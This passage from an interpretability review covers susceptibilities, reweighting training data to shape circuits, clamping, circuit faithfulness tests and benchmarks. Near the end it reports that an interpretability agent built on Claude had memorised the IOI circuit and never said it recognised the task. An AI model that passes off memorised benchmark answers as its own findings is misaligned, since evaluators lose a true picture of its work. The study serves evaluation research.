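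To compare this with the other methods, we can apply the formula to the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, with 100 samples per head and a training step that takes as much compute as three forward passes. For 13 datasets, this gives $144 \times 100 \times (3 + 13) = 230{,}400$ forward passes. In the table, we assume for simplicity that one batch per dataset or task is enough, and we leave out the pass that collects averages for mean ablation.

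| Method | One dataset or task | Thirteen |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 4 | 52 |
| Ablating each head | 145 | 1,885 |
| Patching each head | 146 | 1,898 |
| Susceptibilities | 57,600 | 230,400 |

Susceptibilities take about 400 times as much compute as ablation for one dataset and about 120 times as much for thirteen. With more datasets the ratio approaches $C$, because the compute for sampling is fixed while the compute for forward passes grows with the number of datasets. Ablation also gives a separate loss for every token, so susceptibilities don't cover more tokens. Patching takes much more compute if the experimenter patches each position separately or follows individual paths.

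Baker and colleagues report spending around \$2,000 on one checkpoint of Pythia-410M and \$5,000 on one of Pythia-1.4B. Each model has 384 heads, so this is about \$5 and \$13 per head. Even the 3-million-parameter model took a lot of computation. Calculating the per-token values for its final checkpoint and those of three sister models took 16 A100 processors 50 hours each, or 200 processor-hours per model.

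They expect analysing a whole training run, with checkpoints spaced further apart as training goes on, to take about as much compute as the training itself. They don't consider this prohibitive for models of up to 10 billion parameters, and preliminary work suggests that a fraction of the heads may be enough. For someone who already has a behaviour and a prompt pair in mind, though, attribution patching followed by real patching of the top candidates takes far less compute. The extra compute for susceptibilities is easier to justify when nobody knows yet which behaviours to look for.

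### Independent tests

Most of the evidence for susceptibilities comes from one circle of researchers. Daniel Murfet, for example, co-authored the papers by Baker and colleagues, Gordon and colleagues, and Elliott and Murfet, as well as the largest application so far, *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). That paper computes susceptibilities for a 9-billion-parameter model that scores other models' answers. It measures how the model's losses on a benchmark respond to the training data, so it doesn't test whether the method can identify attention heads. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) applies susceptibilities to systems whose internal structure is known exactly, but these are noisy Turing machines, not trained networks.

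Ji and colleagues' study comes closest to an outside test, though it concerns the local learning coefficient, a closely related measure. They first used ablation, path patching and other standard tools to identify a bracket circuit of 26 components in Pythia-1B, without looking at the geometry of the loss. They then estimated the coefficient for each of the model's 144 components (attention heads and MLP layers). The resulting ranking agreed fairly well with zero ablation on artificial strings (rank correlation 0.64). On natural text with brackets, where they had not identified a circuit, the correlation fell to 0.16.

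The comparison also covered changes over the model's 154 training checkpoints. When the predictions became more sensitive to a component's weights, the damage from ablating that component tended to grow too, with a median correlation of 0.51. But replacing each component's ablation effects with the median over all components gave almost the same figure, 0.50, so much of the agreement reflects a trend across the whole model.

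Ji and colleagues' most worrying result for susceptibilities is that, in Pythia-1B, SGLD with standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to prevent this, the loss had hardly any influence on the samples. They therefore limited their samples to a region where the predictions stay nearly the same. The problem may be less severe in smaller models, but we can't assume without checking that the samples used to estimate a susceptibility are "nearby" in any useful sense.

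No one appears to have independently replicated the susceptibility results on attention heads or published a test of the method on the IOI circuit. By the formula, testing the circuit's 26 heads and 26 others on one dataset of IOI sentences would take about 20,800 forward passes, which is a manageable number. The backup name movers would be the most interesting heads to test, because ablating single heads barely distinguishes them from heads outside the circuit. If their susceptibilities resembled those of the name movers, the method would have detected something that single ablations miss.

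## Changing training data to build or block a circuit

A susceptibility only predicts how a component would respond to different data. The direct test is to train a network on changed data. If repeated word pairs produce the induction circuit, a network that learns less from them should develop weaker induction heads or none, and one that learns more from them should develop the heads sooner.

*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) presents a method for choosing training data by calculating which change in the data should produce a desired change in the network's components.

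### From a desired change to a change in the data

Let $\mu$ be the list of average damages, one for each component, that define the susceptibilities. Let $h$ be the list of amounts by which each data pattern is mixed into the training text. For small changes, and leaving out the constant factor $n\beta$, the response matrix $\chi$ connects the two:

$$d\mu = \chi\,dh, \qquad dh_{\text{opt}} = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}}$$

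The matrix usually has no ordinary inverse, because it has far more tokens than components. The *pseudo-inverse* $\chi^\dagger$ gives the change in data that comes closest to the target, and the smallest such change if several are equally close.

In the earlier four-head network, heads 1 and 2 matter only for pattern P, heads 3 and 4 matter only for pattern Q, and each head's average damage is 0.05. Suppose we want to lower the damage to 0.04 for heads 1 and 2 and raise it to 0.06 for heads 3 and 4. With $n\beta = 10$, the pseudo-inverse gives $h = 0.1$ for P and $-0.1$ for Q, so the share of P should rise from 50% to 60%. The damages then become 0.042 and 0.0625, slightly off the targets because the formula is a linear approximation.

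Some targets are out of reach. Heads 1 and 2 have identical rows, so no change in the mixture can strengthen one and weaken the other, and for that target the pseudo-inverse returns no change at all. It also amplifies weak responses. If $\chi = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$, where $u_k$ is a pattern over components and $v_k$ a pattern over tokens, then

$$dh_{\text{opt}} = \sum_k \frac{1}{\sigma_k}\,(u_k \cdot d\mu_{\text{target}})\,v_k$$

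Dividing by a small $\sigma_k$ magnifies noise in that direction. But if the target is a single $u_k$, the formula reduces to reweighting the tokens in proportion to $v_k$.

### Reweighting the induction pattern

Wang and Murfet tried this on the two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters. They targeted the second principal component of its response matrix, which contrasts the induction circuit with the other heads. They scored each training token on this component, where induction patterns have strongly negative scores, then trained new models, weighting each token's loss according to its score. Tokens scoring below −2 got a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the setting. Tokens scoring above 0 kept a weight of 1, and the weight changed linearly in between. They trained four models with each setting.

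| Weight on strong induction tokens | Induction heads | Variance explained by the second principal component (one model each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost fail to form | 0.98% |
| 1 (ordinary training) | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Form sooner | 2.88% |
| 4 | Form sooner, often three | 2.16% |

Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern, as expected if the two halves of the circuit develop together. The variance share fell sharply when the circuit failed to form but did not grow with the weight.

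The intervention was less selective than the formula suggests. It changed only one end of the direction, whereas $v_k$ also requires an opposite change to word ends. A weight of 0 also changed how the heads responded to word parts, numbers and opening brackets. Ordinary training gave the lowest loss of the four settings on the original text.

The experiment also doesn't show that susceptibilities were needed to find the right tokens. Computing them took about 7.7 billion forward passes, roughly 500 times the compute used to train the model, and a much simpler rule has a similar effect. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, a model with 1 billion parameters received no training signal from tokens that completed a pair already seen in the context, which excluded 31.7% of all tokens. After 5,000 steps, the model correctly continued repeated random sequences 13.3% of the time, compared with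 93.7% after ordinary training. Excluding the same number of tokens at random gave 93.5%, so having less training signal overall doesn't explain the drop.

Wang and Murfet also chose two changes to the training text by hand, without the pseudo-inverse, after looking at the "fin" of space tokens in maps of this model's responses. Replacing every run of spaces with a single space dissolved the fin. Turning about half of the closing curly brackets into runs of up to 50 produced a new fin, ordered by the number of preceding brackets.

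### Choosing between two algorithms

Sometimes two algorithms fit the training data equally well and differ only on other inputs. Wang and Murfet studied small transformers that classify sequences of up to 40 parentheses as correct or incorrect. One rule, Nested, accepts a sequence only if every parenthesis closes properly. The other, Equal-Count, accepts any sequence with as many opening as closing parentheses. The training data exclude sequences on which the rules disagree, such as "))((". The models are then tested on these excluded sequences, where a model that has learned Nested scores near 1 and one that has learned Equal-Count scores near 0.

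Wang and Murfet used the local learning coefficient of the whole network to influence the choice. If two solutions fit $n$ examples equally well, the Bayesian posterior odds are roughly $n^{\Delta\lambda}$ in favour of the one with the lower coefficient, where $\Delta\lambda$ is the difference between the coefficients. Data that raise the coefficient of one solution should therefore make the other more likely. This assumes that ordinary training tends to find solutions with higher posterior probability, which remains a hypothesis.

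They took three existing models closest to each rule and measured how 1,024 training sequences affected their coefficients. Two kinds of sequence stood out:

- "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. They should raise the coefficient of Nested.
- "Almost equal" sequences have two parentheses too many of one kind, and closing parentheses tend to run ahead of opening ones. They should raise the coefficient of Equal-Count.

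Both rules reject all of these sequences, so adding more of them gives no evidence for one rule over the other. Wang and Murfet generated thousands of each kind, replaced other incorrect sequences with them, and trained 100 new models on each dataset.

| Training data | Change in the coefficients | Mean accuracy on excluded sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | Rises for Nested, hardly changes for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
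| More "almost equal" | Falls for both, much more for Nested | 0.497 |

The first change worked as predicted, and all 100 models learned Equal-Count. The second shifted the models towards Nested, but Wang and Murfet had expected it to do so by making Equal-Count more complex, and it made Nested simpler instead. They suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation.

A simpler explanation is that the sequences are hard to reject by counting, since their totals of opening and closing parentheses differ by only two, but their faulty nesting is easy to detect because closing parentheses outnumber opening ones for much of their length. Wang and Murfet had also set aside equally extreme correct sequences because these were harder to interpret, so the data they added only partly followed the calculation. The measurements did identify useful training data, but the second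 result is weak support for the theory behind them. The experiment also treats each network as a whole, so it doesn't locate either algorithm in particular heads.

### Tracing a head to its training examples

Another way to choose data is to find the training examples that helped to form a particular head. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, adapt the classical influence function to do this. They take derivatives only with respect to the head's own weights, and score each training example by its influence on a measure of the head's behaviour. For an induction head, this measure is the amount the head adds directly to the logit of the token to be copied, on repeated random sequences. A positive score means giving the example more weight in training should strengthen this behaviour.

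Researchers retrained four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, and scored every training example from the period when induction heads form. For the smallest model, they scored about a million examples and selected the top 100,000. Ignoring the selected examples delayed or weakened the induction head, and repeating them made it form sooner. Ignoring or repeating random examples had little effect.

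Many of the top examples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of meaningless repeated characters, so a simple search for repetition might have worked as well. Chen and colleagues tested this with a control set matched for repeated word sequences, variety of tokens and type of text. Their selected examples still had a larger effect than the control set. Wang and Murfet's induction experiment lacks this kind of comparison.

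However, the selected examples mostly affected when the induction heads developed. The heads eventually reached similar strengths with or without them. Induction also developed when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the examples in the critical period, so no small set of examples is indispensable. Examples selected for one induction head also changed the others.

Chen and colleagues also found that a standard measure of in-context learning, the drop in loss between early and late tokens of a text, rose and fell with the induction heads. They take this as causal evidence for Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis that these heads play a major role in in-context learning in general. But much of the drop comes from copying. The model trained without copyable tokens in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* was tested on 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming a country's capital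 after a few examples. It averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When none of the examples in the prompt had the same answer as the question, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. Data that build induction heads can therefore improve the standard measure without being necessary for other kinds of in-context learning.

### Fixing part of the circuit throughout training

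Changing the data affects every part of a circuit at once. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) separated the parts by fixing chosen activations at ideal values throughout training, which they call *clamping*. Their two-layer transformers were given two images with arbitrary labels, followed by one of the images again, and were trained to predict its label. The loss plateaued for a long time, then dropped suddenly as induction heads formed.

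A product of three numbers shows how gradual learning can look sudden. Suppose a network must learn $a$, $b$ and $c$ so that $abc = 1$, with loss $(1-abc)^2/2$. The slope of the loss with respect to $a$ has size $(1-abc)\,bc$. If all three numbers start at 0.1, the slope's size is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are instead fixed at 1, it is 0.9, so $a$ initially learns 90 times faster. When all three start small, each changes slowly until the others have grown.

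Singh and colleagues looked for parts of the circuit that behave like these numbers. When they forced an induction head to attend to the correct label, so that the network only had to learn to copy it, the loss fell smoothly. When they instead supplied perfect copying, a short plateau remained, but it almost disappeared when they also supplied the first layer's output. They conclude that three parts interact: passing on information about the previous token, matching the repeated image, and copying the label.

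Using more kinds of image in training slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, while using more labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the complete circuit, so its timing alone would not have shown which part had caused the delay.

Clamping had to use activations rather than weights, because a trained network's first-layer weights were much less useful to a network that started from different random weights. Clamping also gave clearer results than inserting ideal activations into saved checkpoints of an ordinary run. In that test, even copying seemed to appear suddenly, because it had developed alongside the unfinished parts.

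### Which heads carry the behaviour afterwards

These experiments are good evidence that particular data help a circuit to form, but they don't show which heads produce the behaviour in the trained network. In Singh and colleagues' task, the data made induction useful but didn't determine which head would perform it. Any of the eight second-layer heads could learn the solution when it was the only one active throughout training. When all eight were available, one became the strongest, but accuracy was still about 98% after it was ablated.

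Heads and behaviour can also change together without one causing the other, since new data affect the whole network. Wang and Murfet counted induction heads by where they attend, which doesn't establish that they copy. In the model trained without copyable tokens, six of the ten heads with the strongest induction attention pattern lowered the logit of the right token, compared with two in the ordinary model. Chen and colleagues ablated their target head in the 14-million-parameter model and found that its contribution to copying followed its attention score under both interventions. The ablation is what links the head to the behaviour. In the 160-million-parameter model, changing the data weakened some induction heads while others grew stronger, as if they had taken over the role.

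The heads that make up a circuit also change during ordinary training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined ten checkpoints from each of three models with about a billion active parameters. Two thirds of the final induction heads had the right attention pattern within the first 2% of training, but of all the heads in the early or final circuit, only about a third were in both. Some of the early heads later attended mainly to the first token of any text, and ablating them as a group showed that they no longer mattered. Others became duplicate token heads and still contributed to induction, although the test for induction attention no longer detected them.

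## Checking a proposed circuit

A search for a circuit can stop too early, keep components that do nothing, or find only one of several circuits that do the same job, so researchers also test the finished circuit as a whole. Wang and colleagues, who traced the IOI circuit, proposed three criteria for this, and much of the later work builds on them.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $M$ be the full network, $C$ the proposed circuit, and $F(X)$ the average logit difference after an experimenter ablates everything outside $X$. Writing $C \setminus K$ for the circuit without the components in $K$, the criteria are:

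- *Faithfulness.* The circuit alone performs like the network, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- *Completeness.* The two still perform alike after the same damage to both, so $|F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is small for every subset $K$ of the circuit.
- *Minimality.* Every component $v$ matters in at least one situation. For each $v$ there is a set $K$ of other circuit components such that $|F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))|$ is large.

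Suppose a network has three heads. Heads A and B can each supply the right answer, so the logit difference is 3 if at least one of them works and 0 if neither does. Head D has no effect.

| Proposed circuit | Faithfulness gap | Largest completeness gap | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 (without A, the network still has B, but the circuit is empty) | Passes |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | Passes |
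| A, B and D | 0 | 0 | Fails, because removing D never changes anything |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful, but only the second meets all the criteria. The example also shows why minimality needs the set $K$. Removing A from the second circuit changes nothing while B is there, but lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0 once B is gone.

For the IOI circuit, the faithfulness gap is 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit retains 87% of the logit difference. Completeness is harder to establish because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues found only small gaps when they tested random subsets and whole classes of heads. They then built subsets one component at a time to maximize the gap, which reached 3.09, nearly the whole logit difference. These subsets mostly mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not explain them. Every head passed the minimality test,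 though some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a circuit half the size of the full one, leaving out the backup name movers, the negative name movers and a few other heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but tests on random subsets of heads were enough to show that it was less complete.

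Researchers can also use a circuit to predict new behaviour. The IOI circuit works by detecting the repeated name, so repeating the other name too should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. The figure was 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead. They concede that someone could have thought of inserting these sentences without knowing the circuit.

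### Causal scrubbing

The three criteria test which components matter, but not whether the researchers have correctly described what each one does. *Causal scrubbing*, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests both. The experimenter first states a hypothesis about what information each component passes on, then replaces each activation with one from a different input that should be equivalent under that hypothesis, and checks whether the model still performs about as well.

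For example, if a duplicate token head passes on only the position of the first "John", replacing its output with its output on any other sentence where the repeated name first appears at that position should not reduce performance. If performance drops, the head was passing on something else that the network used.

The full procedure treats every path from input to output separately, because a component may pass different information along different paths. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the procedure impractical. GPT-2 small has $26^{12}$ paths, or about $10^{17}$, because in each of its 12 layers a path can go through any one of 12 heads or none, and then through the MLP or around it.

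### Faithfulness scores that move with the method

Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two measured their circuits the same way. The studies differed in whether they ablated components or connections, which replacement values they used, and whether they ablated every position in the text or only some.

These choices greatly affect the IOI circuit's score. The original 87% came from mean-ablating whole heads outside the circuit at specific positions. Ablating connections instead gave substantially higher scores. When this was done at specific positions, the median was well over 100%, meaning the circuit outperformed the network. This is worrying because that version most closely matches the circuit Wang and colleagues describe. Ablating at every position lowered the scores, and some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit preferred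 the wrong name.

A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the network's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 100%. Dividing sentence by sentence gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores for the same circuit by dividing first. Scores for single sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the network on average but not on many individual sentences.

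The correct circuit can also depend on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny network compiled from a program that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but is unnecessary when its activation is replaced with one from another input, which carries the same information. This explains why ACDC, the algorithm that prunes connections one at a time, did poorly on compiled networks when tested with corrupted activations. The answer key listed the connections needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used a key that matched the ablation used in the search, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

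They conclude that the choice of ablation is part of what defines the task. A researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all should use zero ablation. Mean ablation suits a researcher who only wants to know how the model chooses between names.

### Published circuits under statistical tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two came from compiled networks. The other four were the IOI circuit, the induction circuit, a circuit for completing years ("greater-than") and one for variable names in Python documentation ("docstring"). The strictest tests were:

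- *Equivalence.* The circuit and the full network should each score higher on about half of the examples.
- *Independence.* Once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to that of the full network.
- *Minimality.* Removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a randomly added path, which presumably does nothing.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
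|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit can fail the equivalence test even when it performs almost as well as the network, since one that scored very slightly lower on every example would fail completely. The minimality test removes connections only from the intact circuit, so it can flag redundant parts, like heads A and B in the three-head example. The IOI circuit was deliberately defined to include backup heads, which could explain some of its failure. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its connections, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

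The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's connections, so they are not arbitrary selections.

Removing a circuit and measuring the damage is a poor test by itself. When activations were replaced with those from corrupted prompts, ablating the entire network did less damage on the IOI and greater-than tasks than ablating only the circuit. This didn't happen with zero ablation. Earlier work on IOI also found that ablating the 26 circuit heads lowers the logit difference more than ablating all 144 heads.

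### Several explanations that all pass

A circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines networks small enough to check every candidate. One of these networks has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways. For example, a network could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it could check whether either "first but not second" or "second but not first" holds.

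The team listed every subnetwork and kept those that computed XOR without error. Many did, and even within a single subnetwork, logical operations could be assigned to the neurons in several consistent ways. The team also searched in the other direction, starting from algorithms. They tested only two candidates, and each matched the network perfectly in several places. In every match, swapping the neurons' activations between inputs changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted.

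These explanations are incompatible because they attribute the same behaviour to different intermediate steps or different neurons. One response the paper considers is to accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or lets people control it. The other is to require stricter or additional criteria. Tiny networks trained on logical functions could be unusual in having this problem, so the next step is to look for it in language models.

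### Different inputs, different circuits

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, kept the task fixed and varied only how common its words were. Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model has to continue with the target, which is the kind of copying that induction heads do. In the corrupted prompt, random words replace the repetition.

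The team drew the words from four frequency bands and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, with fresh words each time. This produced 75 circuits and took about 736 GPU hours. In all but the smallest model, every circuit retained at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own kind of prompt. Removing any of the circuits reduced accuracy to almost zero.

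But the circuits looked different. In the table, overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
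| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits found for different word-frequency bands overlap slightly less than circuits found for the same band, and the difference is statistically reliable in every model. But each circuit works almost as well on the other bands as on its own, so the lower overlap doesn't show that the model handles rare and common words by different mechanisms. Most of the variation also appears between runs on the same band. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the connections recurred in all three such runs, yet the circuits performed equally well on each other's prompts.

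Bayat Makou and colleagues call this *phantom specialization*. They think the model has several routes for the same computation, so it can do without many of the connections individually. ACDC removes connections one at a time and has to keep one route, and small differences in the prompts determine which. Consistent with this, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the accuracy in every model but the smallest. The standard pair of previous-token and induction heads was mostly in the part that all the circuits shared.

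In another experiment, which did not depend on the circuits, the researchers swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the prompt that supplied the residual stream at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

They also checked that their procedure could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or look up the answer in a memorised table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In six of the models, direct ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and lookup relied on MLP layers. In these models, the overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules, and a circuit for one rule worked poorly for the other. The procedure can therefore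 detect some differences, although the separation between attention heads and MLP layers is unusually clear.

Some of the other evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports that connections specific to one band improve accuracy on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. But these improvements equal the whole gap between the shared core and the complete circuit, so the added connections probably include many that several bands share, which would help other bands anyway. The table's averages also hide an asymmetry. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on more common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

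A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points also remained for each circuit's own band. It disappeared under zero ablation, which the researchers take as a sign that the ablation method caused it. But zero ablation reduced the larger models to near chance, where hardly any advantage could have shown up.

A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, where the model chooses between "is" and "are", gave the same main result. The circuits again differed between bands, but about as much as they did between runs on the same band, and they transferred well.

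The study also shows that circuits can seem more faithful than they are when researchers keep all of a component's outgoing connections if at least one of them is in the circuit, as many studies do. With only the connections shared by all five conditions, Pythia-1.4B had an accuracy of about 12%. Keeping every outgoing connection of the same components raised this by 85 percentage points.

Gradient-based scores also vary greatly from input to input, according to Bayat Makou and colleagues, who cite a second 2025 study by a team including Maxime Méloux, the lead author of *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*.

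### Networks with a known circuit

Researchers can check a search method directly if they already know the network's circuit. They know the circuits of compiled networks, but the weights of these networks look unlike those that training produces. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 85 transformers trained to contain the circuits of compiled programs. The training aims to make swapping a component's activation between inputs change the output in the same way as swapping the corresponding variable in the program, and to make components outside the circuit have no effect. The collection also includes a six-layer transformer trained to contain a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

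Researchers can count the connections a method misses or wrongly includes when they test it on a network trained to implement a known circuit. But this training assigns each role to a chosen component and no others, so it probably leaves little of the redundancy that makes circuits in ordinary models hard to identify.

### A shared benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods on ordinary language models with fixed prompt pairs. The tasks are indirect object identification (IOI), arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, and the models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. A private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the answers.

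The benchmark measures faithfulness relative to an empty circuit, in which everything is ablated:

$$f(C) = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

Each method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. With $C_k$ the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the connections, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

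The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a method finds components that help with the task, so higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits depart from the full network in either direction, so 0 is best. If one method's circuits all have a faithfulness of 1.2 and another's all have 0.9, the first scores better on CPR (1.2 against 0.9) and the second on CMD (0.1 against 0.2). A circuit's faithfulness can exceed 1 if it leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. For the IOI model from *InterpBench*, whose true connections are known, the benchmark instead measures how well a method ranks those connections above the rest.

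Mueller and colleagues found that attribution patching methods and learned masks performed best. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that a version of EAP-IG, which averages gradients over several points between the two prompts, scored highest on average. Arad and colleagues report particularly good results in the benchmark's 2025 shared task from combining several methods and from filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

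The ranking may not hold for small circuits. The integrals weight all circuit sizes equally, so circuits with up to 10% of the connections determine only about a tenth of each score. On the copying task, at the sizes ACDC chose, EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the accuracy of the four larger Pythia models, while ACDC's recovered 79% to 99%. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many connections to recover half the accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues explain that EAP-IG ranks connections independently, so the top ones may not join up into a working circuit.

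### Published circuits as answer keys

Many studies instead score a new method by its agreement with a circuit people found by hand, as Zhang and colleagues did with their gradient method and the IOI circuit. Such agreement is reassuring, but the IOI circuit is incomplete and contains connections that a search could drop, so a method that improved on it would score lower.

The problem is greater when an AI system does the research. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 that designs experiments to work out what each component of a given circuit does. GPT-5 compared the agent's explanations with those from six published analyses. The agent seemed competitive with the human experts, though no better than the same model reading a fixed set of results once.

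Some disagreements pointed to problems in the published analyses. One analysis had labelled head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on 150 ordinary texts the head gave its largest attention weight to the previous token only 42% of the time.

Claude had also memorised the IOI circuit. Without any experiments, it correctly listed the three name movers and four S-inhibition heads by layer and number, though it made mistakes about the duplicate token heads. During the analysis it never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the published terms. But when it read the fixed set of results, it described head 9.9 as following a "name mover" pattern. To test how much it relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy fell substantially once the scrambled share exceeded 70%, so it was using the results to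 some extent. Below that level its accuracy barely changed, either because Claude remembered the answers or because it could still read the noisy data.

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. If two heads have the same function, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. By this measure, the experts' groups of heads were more coherent than random groups in all five tasks tested. The check evaluates only the grouping, so a coherent group can still be described incorrectly.

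### A checklist for judging a circuit claim

1. Look for the exact prompts, metric and ablation, and for a second kind of ablation that gives a similar result. Seth and colleagues build six different checks into their library for this reason.
2. Check that the test matches the claim. If the claim is about particular connections or positions, the experimenters should have ablated everything except those.
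3. Ask for the spread of scores across prompts as well as the average.
4. Compare the circuit with random circuits of the same size, and see whether anyone searched deliberately for damage that separates it from the full network.
5. Find out how many times the researchers ran the search, with how many different samples of prompts, and which parts recurred.
6. If the claim is that two circuits are different mechanisms, run each one on the other's inputs.
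7. Give more weight to a prediction about new inputs than to a high score on the prompts used to find the circuit.
8. If the main evidence is agreement with a published circuit, check how well that circuit has held up and whether an AI system could have memorised it.
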